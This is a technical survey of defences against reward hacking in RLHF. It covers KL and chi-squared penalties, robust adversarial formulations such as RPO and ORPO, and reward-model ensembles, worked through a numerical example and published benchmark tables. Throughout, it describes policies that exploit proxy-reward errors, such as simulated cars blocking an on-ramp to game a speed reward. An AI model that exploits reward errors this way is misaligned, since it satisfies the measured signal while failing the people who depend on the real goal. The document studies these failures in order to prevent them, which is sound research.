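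If the true reward is in the set, the true value of every policy, trained or not, is at least its proxy value minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The rule limits an exponential average of the reward reductions under the reference policy. An adversary who lowers some rewards must therefore raise others, and larger reductions require disproportionately large increases. Lowering the reward of a rare response requires less compensation, because each reduction is weighted by the response's reference probability. Even by raising all the other rewards without limit, the adversary could lower the reward of response y by no more than β log(1/π_ref(y)). In the running example at β = 1, these limits are 0.51 for A, 0.97 for B and 3.91 for C.

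A larger β makes the set larger. Eysenbach and Levine reached the opposite conclusion for an entropy bonus, and Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to leaving the reference policy out of the constraint. Derman and colleagues start from a chosen set and derive the penalty, and they associate the KL penalty with a smaller set.

### The adversary in the running example

At β = 1, the trained policy has a proxy value of 2.10 and a KL of 0.39, so the penalised objective is 1.71. The adversary's best reply is:

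| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 |
| Trained probability | 0.295 | 0.508 | 0.197 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Worst reduction | −0.71 | 0.29 | 2.29 |
| Reward after reduction | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |

The adversary lowers the rewards of the two responses that training made more likely and raises the reward of A, which training made less likely. All three responses then have the same reward, so no change to the policy would improve its expected reward. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. It holds only at the optimal policy. For the reference policy, for example, the worst-case reduction is zero for every response, so the rewards stay at 1, 2 and 4, and making C more likely would still increase the expected reward.

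Indifference also limits the significance of a theorem by Husain and colleagues, who prove that a policy trained with a penalty is optimal for the worst-case reward. Here the worst-case reward is 1.71 for every response, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always gives C. Their proof shows that in tasks with many steps, every policy likewise earns the same total under the worst-case reward, given a technical condition that entropy bonuses can satisfy. Being optimal for that reward is therefore little reason to prefer a policy.

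### Whether the true reward is in the set

The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, so the proxy must be reduced by 0, 0 and 4 to match them. The exponential average of these reductions is 0.98 + 0.02 × 54.6 = 2.07, which is above the limit of 1, so the true reward lies outside the set.

Whatever the value of β, the set excludes errors that consist only of overestimates, although these are the most natural picture of reward hacking. If a proxy overrates some responses and underrates none, every term exp(Δ/β) is at least 1 and some are larger, so the average exceeds 1.

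There is a way to get some guarantee anyway. Adding a constant to all the true rewards leaves their meaning unchanged, and adding 0.73 puts them exactly on the edge of the set. The policy's true value plus 0.73 must then be at least 1.71, which guarantees a true value of 0.98. For any policy and any error, the same step gives:

true value ≥ proxy value − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log(Σ π_ref exp((r − r_true)/β))

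The last term is the price of the reward model's errors. For three of the policies in the running example, the formula gives:

| Penalty strength β | Penalised objective | Deduction for errors | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The guarantee holds in every row, but it is always below 1.36, the true value of the reference policy, which the developer had before any training. At β = 1, the same formula gives the reference policy a guarantee of 0.71, so training raised the guarantee to 0.98 while the true value fell from 1.36 to 1.31. The developer also could not have calculated any of these guarantees, because the deduction depends on the true reward.

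So a policy can be robust to reward error in this sense and still hack the reward. The equivalence redescribes the penalised policy without changing it, and at β = 1 the policy still gives C ten times as often as the reference does. The equivalence does provide a lower bound on the policy's value for the rewards in the set, but that bound can be much lower than the true value before training.

The guarantee is more useful when errors go in both directions. Suppose the proxy overrates C by only 2 and underrates A and B by 0.14 each. These errors are just inside the set, so the β = 1 policy is guaranteed a true value of at least 1.71. Its true value is 1.82, compared with 1.54 for the reference policy.

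Ordinary accuracy checks don't show which case applies. The proxy's average error under the reference policy is only 0.08, but that is enough to double the exponential average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) attributes such mismatches between a reward model's measured error and the quality of the resulting policy mainly to the distribution shift that optimisation causes.

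### Experiments with altered rewards

Husain and colleagues tested the idea by training simulated robots on the wrong reward. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds ε times the policy's entropy to the reward. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and ε corresponds to β.

In Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or lower. This made poor positions look much better, although the upright position still had the highest reward. They then measured performance on the original reward over 1,000 episodes. Policies trained with some entropy did better than those trained with none, but too much entropy (ε = 1) hurt performance. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, they added about 3 to rewards of zero or below. Some entropy again helped, and a large amount (ε = 2.5)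 made results worse.

These results broadly agree with the theory, but they aren't a clean test of it. The alterations only raised rewards, so the original reward is the training reward with some values lowered. As with C, it lies outside the set unless one adds a constant. Entropy also encourages exploration, and Husain and colleagues acknowledge that regularised objectives can be smoother and train more stably. Any of these effects could explain why a little entropy helped. The harm from a large entropy bonus is easier to explain, because the bonus makes the agent act more randomly whether or not the reward is wrong.

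Brekelmans and colleagues used a small grid world to show how the adversary changes the reward. The agent gains 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises it for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty lets the policy withstand larger reward reductions but lowers the value of the penalised objective. The experiment doesn't test whether real reward errors resemble the calculated reductions.

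In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ichihara and colleagues restated the KL result for best-of-n sampling and tried the idea on language models. Their KL version draws one of the n responses at random, with probabilities given by the penalised optimum, instead of keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. They generated 128 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored them with five proxy reward models on three datasets, and judged the results with a separate gold model.

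The version with the guarantee won between 1% and 42% of comparisons with ordinary best-of-n, and in 10 of the 15 combinations of proxy and dataset it had a lower win rate than a response chosen at random. Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the reward errors may have been larger than the set allows, but they didn't measure the errors. They also point out that the reference model's probabilities may have little to do with quality, partly because the model gives short responses higher probabilities.

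Neither explanation seems sufficient. As β approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, which is ordinary best-of-n, so the win rate should approach 50%. But the KL version performed poorly at every β tested, down to 0.0001. This suggests a problem with the implementation or with the estimated probabilities, so the experiment is weak evidence against the KL penalty itself.

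Another penalty is based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between dissimilar responses. Its adversary can change two responses' rewards by different amounts only to the extent that the responses differ in meaning, no matter how rare either response is. This penalty roughly tied with best-of-n, winning 49.5–51.2% of comparisons. A simple penalty on short responses, with no worst-case theory behind it, did slightly better, winning up to 54.8%.

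### From an adversarial reward model to a fine-tuning loss

The KL set depends only on the reference policy and β. It is the same whether the developers collected a hundred comparisons or a million, and whether or not any of them included C. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start instead from an adversary who has to respect the preference data, and work out which penalty this produces. Their objective is:

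maximise over π: min over r of { η E[r(x, y) − r(x, y_base) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r) }

Here y comes from the policy being trained and y_base from a fixed baseline policy. L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of reward model r on the comparisons. The adversary chooses a reward model that gives the policy a low score while still fitting the data, and η sets the balance between the two. Without the baseline's reward, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount and fit the data equally well.

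In the running example, if no comparison included C, the adversary could give C the lowest possible score without worsening the fit. How strongly a KL penalty discourages C would still depend only on C's rarity and β.

Solving this game directly would be impractical for a language model, but three steps turn it into an ordinary loss:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and minimum, so that the adversary chooses a reward model first and the policy replies. The policy's problem is then the standard KL-regularised one, whose best value is β log Z(x).
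2. What remains is a minimisation over reward models of η E[−r(x, y_base) + β log Z(x)] + L(r).
3. Replace r with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, as in DPO. The two β log Z terms cancel and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

Apart from a constant, the result is:

minimise over π: ηβ E[−log π(y_base|x)] + DPO loss

The first term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on the baseline responses, which in Liu and colleagues' experiments are the preferred responses in the dataset. Other researchers had already combined such a loss with preference training, and the derivation gives a theoretical reason for doing so. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

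A small example shows what the fine-tuning term does. A prompt has a good, a middling and a bad response, and the data contains only one comparison, in which the good response is preferred to the middling one. The DPO loss is smallest when the middling response has a probability of zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A policy that gives the bad response half the time therefore minimises the loss. With the fine-tuning term added, the good response gets all the probability. Changing β in DPO wouldn't have the same effect because, as Liu and colleagues note, it changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction.

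The theory needs several assumptions:

- The true reward must belong to the class of reward models that the adversary can choose from, and the raters' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model for that reward.
- The data must cover the policy that serves as the standard of comparison, although they need not cover every possible policy.
- Swapping the maximum and minimum requires the class of reward models to be compact and to satisfy a form of convexity. Linear reward models can satisfy it, but the paper doesn't establish it for neural networks in general.

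Under these conditions, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward against any well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The method deals with errors that come from too little data, but the first assumption is a serious limit. If raters consistently prefer padded answers, padding is part of the "true" reward in this theory, and more data will only make the adversary's scores agree with the raters'.

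The bound is also too large to guarantee anything for datasets of ordinary size, though the theorem does show that more data helps. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward, and for R = 4 this factor is about 3,100. With 60,000 comparisons, the bound on the shortfall is then at least 7.7, even under the most favourable values of everything else, although the shortfall cannot exceed 4.

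The experiments found modest gains. Liu and colleagues followed two published recipes for training Zephyr chat models of about 7 billion parameters, one of them with roughly 60,000 prompts, and compared DPO with and without the extra loss:

| Measure | DPO, first recipe | RPO, first recipe | DPO, second recipe | RPO, second recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in direct comparison (GPT-4 as judge) | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
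| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Each direct comparison used only 150 prompts, so the sampling error is about 4 percentage points and neither win rate is conclusive alone, though all the differences favour RPO. With the second recipe and a variant of the loss averaged over tokens, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 45.3% to 49.9%. Results on science questions and programming were equal or slightly better, except for a 0.2-point drop on the harder science questions.

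It is less clear that reduced over-optimisation caused these gains. The main evidence is that the preferred responses kept a higher probability during training than under DPO. But the fine-tuning loss raises this probability directly, so it would probably have stayed higher whether or not the policy was exploiting errors. Tracking a gold reward during training would have been a more direct test, but the experiments didn't include this.

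Liu and colleagues also extend the theorem to new prompts. The bound grows by a factor equal to the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in training. If a kind of prompt in use never appeared in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. To argue that the training prompts covered their benchmarks, they reduced 1,536-dimensional representations of the prompts to two dimensions and plotted them. The benchmark prompts fell within the area of the training prompts. Prompts that look close in such a plot can still differ in most of the other dimensions, so the overlap is only rough evidence of coverage.

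## Chi-squared and occupancy penalties

A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more often the policy gives a response than the reference model does, so making an extremely rare response fairly common adds little to the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this lets a policy get unlimited proxy reward without any gain in true reward. Other researchers have since proposed penalties that grow much faster on rare responses.

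### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their results depend on how common extreme values are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax). Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

If the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, then for any M and any ε > 0, however large M and small ε are, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. Such a policy raises the total probability of all responses with proxy rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these responses has a reward above t, so together they add about c to the average. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(reward > t)). With a heavy tail,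 this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely change its average, so almost all of the increase in proxy reward is error.

With light tails, a limited KL allows only a limited gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

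A language model has finitely many responses of a given length, so its rewards are bounded and the heavy-tailed case can only be an approximation. The approximation can still matter. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and a mistaken reward of 10⁶, and every other reward is near zero. Raising its probability to 0.001 adds 1,000 to the average reward for a KL of about 0.02. The chi-squared divergence of the same change is about 10⁶, because it squares the probability ratio:

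χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, going from the reference policy to π changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times √χ², where χ² is this divergence. Here the standard deviation is about 1 and √χ² is about 1,000, so the limit almost equals the actual gain. The limit also holds for heavy-tailed errors if their variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, a policy can again gain a great deal while its chi-squared divergence stays near zero.

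Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that outputting it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

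So these reward models show little sign of the heavy-tailed problem, although a stronger search might find more extreme sequences. Training would also almost never sample such a response if its probability were 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues are more concerned about future sources of reward, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping large rewards would prevent the problem, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

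Kwa and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between the error and the true reward, which can cause over-optimisation even when errors are light-tailed. The running example has this dependence, since C's error is only 4 but falls on the worst response. Errors can also cause over-optimisation when they average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, such errors occur only among responses of middling quality, so selecting for an extreme proxy reward selects those responses and average quality does not improve.

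### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added a chi-squared penalty to DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation, uses the penalty β(KL + ½χ²). With R(y) for the reward of response y and w(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y), setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives:

R(y) = β(w(y) + log w(y)) + a constant for the prompt

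DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels and the only essential change to the loss is to replace log w with w + log w. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the formula holds for every response. The new term w matters most for responses that have become much more common. Under a KL penalty, w grows exponentially with the reward, but with the added term it grows roughly in proportion to the reward once w is large.

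In the running example, the new penalty at β = 1 lowers the probability of C to 0.05, compared with 0.20 under KL alone, and the policy's true value is 1.43. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.25 raises the true value to 1.55, with probabilities of 0.72 for B and 0.17 for C. A KL penalty of the same strength would produce C 99% of the time, and the best true value under any KL penalty was 1.41. However, the example suits the new method because its rare response is bad.

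The method's guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over the responses of a comparison policy π*, which equals 1 + χ²(π* ‖ π_ref). With n comparisons, the trained policy's shortfall against π* is at most proportional to √(coverage/n). The preference data need to cover only π*, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy that training might produce. In the example, the coefficient is 2.6 for the policy that always gives B and 50 for the policy that always gives C, so the same guarantee takes about 19 times as many comparisons for the second policy.

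Like Regularized Preference Optimization, the method protects against errors that come from too few comparisons, but not against a bias that raters share.

### Occupancy measures

Small changes in an agent's behaviour can lead to very different situations over many steps. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a bad state it can't leave, and the trained policy has a 1% chance. The KL between their actions is only 0.014 at each step, but after 100 steps the trained policy has a 63% chance of being in the bad state, compared with 10% for the reference policy.

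Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure the divergence between the situations that the two policies reach. A policy's occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the share of its time that it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted by a factor γ:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1{state s and action a at step t}]

A policy's average reward is the average of R(s, a) over its occupancy distribution, so the mathematics for single responses also applies here. When a chatbot gives one response to each prompt, there is only one step, so a penalty on occupancy is the same as a penalty on responses. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

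They also prove that penalising divergence between action distributions cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any penalty in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, at any strength, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised objective while lowering the true reward.

### Two bounds on the true reward

Any guarantee about true reward needs an assumption that links true reward to the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two have correlation r > 0 over the states and actions the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, the β = 1 policy in the running example hacks the reward and the β = 2 policy doesn't.

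For the derivation, let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy reward, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The average of Z̃ under the new policy is m, its proxy gain in standard deviations. Under the reference, Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By Cauchy-Schwarz, its average under the new policy is at most √(1 − r²) √χ². Rearranging gives:

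true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [m − √(1 − r²) √χ²]

Here σ_true is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference, and χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. The corresponding training objective is the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation r is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

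Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but calculate the exact worst case. Their uncertainty set contains every reward with correlation r to the proxy and a fixed mean and variance under the reference. Any such reward, once standardised, has two parts:

Z = r Z̃ + √(1 − r²) D

D has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The policy's shift splits in the same way. With w for the ratio μ_π/μ_ref, w − 1 equals m Z̃ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The variance of w − 1 is χ², so the variance of the remainder is χ² − m². The adversary does most harm by choosing D to point directly against the remainder, which gives:

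worst true gain/σ_true = r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

ORPO's penalty covers the whole shift, whereas the max-min penalty covers only the part that does not follow the proxy, because the assumed correlation already fixes the value of the rest. The max-min formula gives the exact minimum over the set, so ORPO's bound can never exceed it.

Neither formula guarantees an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r below 1 there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy raises their bound above zero. Optimising the bound perfectly would still be safe in such an environment, because the reference policy scores zero.

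### The bounds in the running example

Under the reference policy, the standard deviation is 0.605 for the proxy rewards and 0.52 for the true rewards, and their correlation is 0.51. At β = 2, the proxy gain m is 0.397 and χ² is 0.175. The max-min formula gives 0.513 × 0.397 − 0.858 × 0.130 = 0.092 standard deviations, or 0.048 in the original units. For the three KL-trained policies:

| Penalty strength β | χ² | Actual change in true value | Max-min bound | ORPO bound |
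|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | +0.048 | +0.048 | +0.039 |
| 1 | 1.77 | −0.050 | −0.050 | −0.053 |
| 0.5 | 23.9 | −0.818 | −0.818 | −1.045 |

The max-min bound matches the actual change every time because there are only three responses, so a reward function is a list of three numbers. Fixing its mean and its correlation with the proxy leaves one direction in which it can vary, and fixing its variance leaves two points along that direction. One is the true reward, and the other gives A, B and C rewards of 1.33, 1.21 and 4.98, which makes C an excellent response. The true reward is the worse of the two for the policies in the table. With more responses, the possible reward functions form a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere, as Liu and colleagues show in proving that their solution is the true minimum. The true reward is then very unlikely to be exactly the worst point on it.

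Unlike the set behind the KL penalty, this set contains the true reward, even though the proxy errs only by overestimating. The policy that maximises the max-min bound chooses B 86% of the time and C 14%, for a true value of 1.73. The policy that maximises the ORPO objective chooses C slightly more often, for a true value of 1.69. Both do much better than the best KL penalty, but they still choose C sometimes because correlation alone can't rule out that C is excellent.

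### Results for occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings, each with a proxy that leads to reward hacking:

- In a traffic simulator, the policy controls a few cars among human drivers. The proxy rewards average speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so that traffic on the motorway moves faster.
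- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The proxy measures the cost of treatment and the true reward measures health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every plant looks watered.
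- In the RLHF setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
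|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy matters most in the glucose and pandemic environments, where penalising actions left the policy barely better than the reference, or no better. In the glucose simulator, doses only slightly smaller than the reference policy's can leave the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. With a chi-squared occupancy penalty, the policy came close to the score of −43.4 achieved by a policy trained directly on the true reward.

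Evidence for replacing KL with chi-squared is weaker. In the tomato environment, chi-squared was clearly better than KL when applied to occupancy but slightly worse when applied to actions. In the RLHF setting, its advantage was 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. Chi-squared did work over a wider range of penalty strengths, which is useful when nobody can measure the true reward. The table doesn't cover that situation, because the researchers chose each penalty strength using the true reward.

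### Estimating the density ratio

Both ORPO and the max-min method need the ratio of the two occupancy measures, which no one can calculate directly in a large environment. They estimate it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d(s, a) = log(μ_π/μ_ref), and the average of e^d − 1 over the policy's own experience then estimates χ². ORPO alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy with PPO on this adjusted reward:

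proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) e^(d(s, a))

Estimating the penalty for single responses doesn't require a discriminator, because each response's probability can be computed directly under both language models. Laidlaw and colleagues average w + 1/w − 2 over the policy's responses. Like the K3 estimator of KL, this estimator is correct on average and never negative.

When Liu and colleagues ran the original ORPO code, the discriminator hardly learned anything. Its loss in the traffic simulator stayed near 1.4, about what a network would get by always assigning the two policies equal probability (2 log 2 ≈ 1.39). It is therefore uncertain how far ORPO's results come from the penalty in the theory. With many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. The better estimates raised the true reward in the pandemic and glucose simulators but lowered it in the traffic and tomato settings.

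Liu and colleagues prove an error bound containing a term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data.

### Results for the max-min method

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five settings. Their reference scores differ somewhat from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In this table, "ORPO+" is ORPO with the better-trained discriminator. True rewards for glucose are again in thousands, and the worst-case columns are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy.

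| Setting | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: ORPO+ | True: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: ORPO+ | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
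| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

The max-min method greatly improved the worst case in three settings and achieved a higher true reward than the reference policy in all five. ORPO had a higher true reward than max-min for traffic, tomatoes and RLHF, but the comparison gives ORPO an advantage because its penalty strength came from a search that used the true reward. Averaging five reward models, another common defence, reached 16.12 in the RLHF setting.

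All the worst-case scores are negative, which is a more serious problem than the comparison with ORPO. The reference policy scores exactly zero because every reward in the set has the same average under it, so a policy that fully optimised the max-min objective could not score below zero. The trained policies therefore have no guarantee of improvement, and their good true rewards show only that the actual reward was much more favourable to them than the worst one in the set.

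A smaller uncertainty set gave better guarantees. In a second version of the method, the adversary can choose only non-negative weights on known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulator. The worst case then rose above the reference policy, to +0.20 for traffic and +0.65 for the pandemic. The pandemic policy also had the best true reward in that setting, −9.90. But the gain depended on knowing the right features. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, some of which were absent from training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

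### States the reference never visits

Both bounds require the policy to avoid every state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for such pairs, so it could be arbitrarily low, and the exact chi-squared divergence is infinite if the policy visits them. But an estimated ratio is finite and may be too small to keep the policy away. In the traffic simulator, the ORPO policy spent about 0.04% of its time on pairs that were apparently new. A better-trained discriminator halved this, and the max-min method reduced it to zero.

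Liu and colleagues leave new situations out of their worst-case scores. In the tomato grid world, they counted these situations and found that the max-min policy spent 0.001% of its time in them, compared with 0.003% for ORPO+. ORPO+ scores better in familiar situations, so the max-min policy has the better overall worst case only if a new situation could be worth less than about −13,500 standard deviations.

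The discriminator detected no new situations in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to recognise rare events.

A language model gives every token some probability, so strictly speaking no response is unseen. But the ratio for an improbable response can be extremely large, and an average over a few samples will usually leave it out.

### Choosing r without the true reward

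The correlation r depends on the true reward, so developers have to estimate or guess it. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one option, obtaining true rewards for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, calculating a confidence interval for the correlation, and using its lower end.

This approach can fail when errors are rare. In the running example, a sample of 100 labelled responses has a 13% chance of containing no C. The estimated correlation would then be 1, because the proxy is exactly right about A and B, and the usual confidence interval would have zero width. The max-min objective produces the same policy, with a true value of 1.73, for any assumed r up to 0.89, but above that its policy gives C every time, for a true value of 0. A single C in a typical sample of 100 would lower the estimate to about 0.72, which is low enough to avoid the policy that always gives C.

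Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r and chose among them mainly by worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. All five chosen policies beat their reference policies, but for glucose, r = 0.8 would have given a better true reward (−33.3 instead of −48.2).

They also suggest starting with a moderate value of r when nothing is known about r, because values of 0.3 to 0.4 were the most robust for traffic and tomatoes. Their other results don't support this as a general rule. At r = 0.3 and 0.4, the glucose policies scored −118.3 and −113.5, well below the reference policy's −79.7, and the pandemic policies scored about −19, compared with −12.0 for the reference. A low r should make training more cautious and keep the policy near the reference, so these much lower scores suggest errors in estimating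 or optimising the penalty, which a better choice of r would not necessarily fix. Liu and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case regret over all values of r as a more principled approach, but they haven't tested it.

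## Penalising uncertainty in the reward model

The correlation r describes a whole reward model with a single number. Another approach, called pessimism, estimates the uncertainty of the reward for each response and lowers the score where the uncertainty is large. It requires no true rewards, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a score, so the uncertainty estimate has to come from another source.

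### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models, known together as an ensemble, and used their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. If R₁ to R_K are the scores that K models give a response, the policy can train on any of these:

Mean: (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

Minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_K

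Variance rule: mean − λ × variance of R₁, …, R_K

One large overestimate can still raise the mean, so averaging is not pessimistic. Taking the minimum avoids an overestimate as long as at least one model doesn't share it. The variance rule lowers the score of any response on which the models disagree, and λ controls the size of the penalty.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five models trained on the same data, differing only in their random seed, which set the data order and the last layer's starting values. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

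With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% with noisy labels. The minimum and the variance rule showed no over-optimisation even with 12,500 samples per prompt, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it completely only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to stop it, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

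Training on the mean score moved the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed, and the pessimistic rules prevented this. With noisy labels, the variance of the scores grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule.

### The entropic reward

The three rules look unrelated, and Coste and colleagues chose λ by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each model's score an equal probability. An adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a price that depends on how far Q is from p:

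effective reward = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives the entropic reward:

effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

In this formula, a larger β makes the adversary weaker because moving away from p is penalised more heavily. In the set of rewards corresponding to the KL penalty, a larger β made the adversary stronger. Hahami and colleagues use the policy's penalty strength as β in both cases, but point out that the two values could differ.

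To see how the three rules follow, it helps to expand the logarithm:

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p, and κ₃ measures its asymmetry. As β grows, every term after the first vanishes, leaving only the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, so the result is that score. If p is a normal distribution, the series stops after the second term, which gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

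Suppose five reward models agree on A and B in the running example but score C at 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0. Their mean for C is 4, the same as the original proxy's score. At β = 1, the adversary puts 97% of the probability on the model that scored C at 0. The expected reward is then 0.13 and the adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities is 1.45, so the effective reward is 1.58. The table compares the rules at three penalty strengths.

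| Rule | Reward of C, β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | True value, β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 0.54 |
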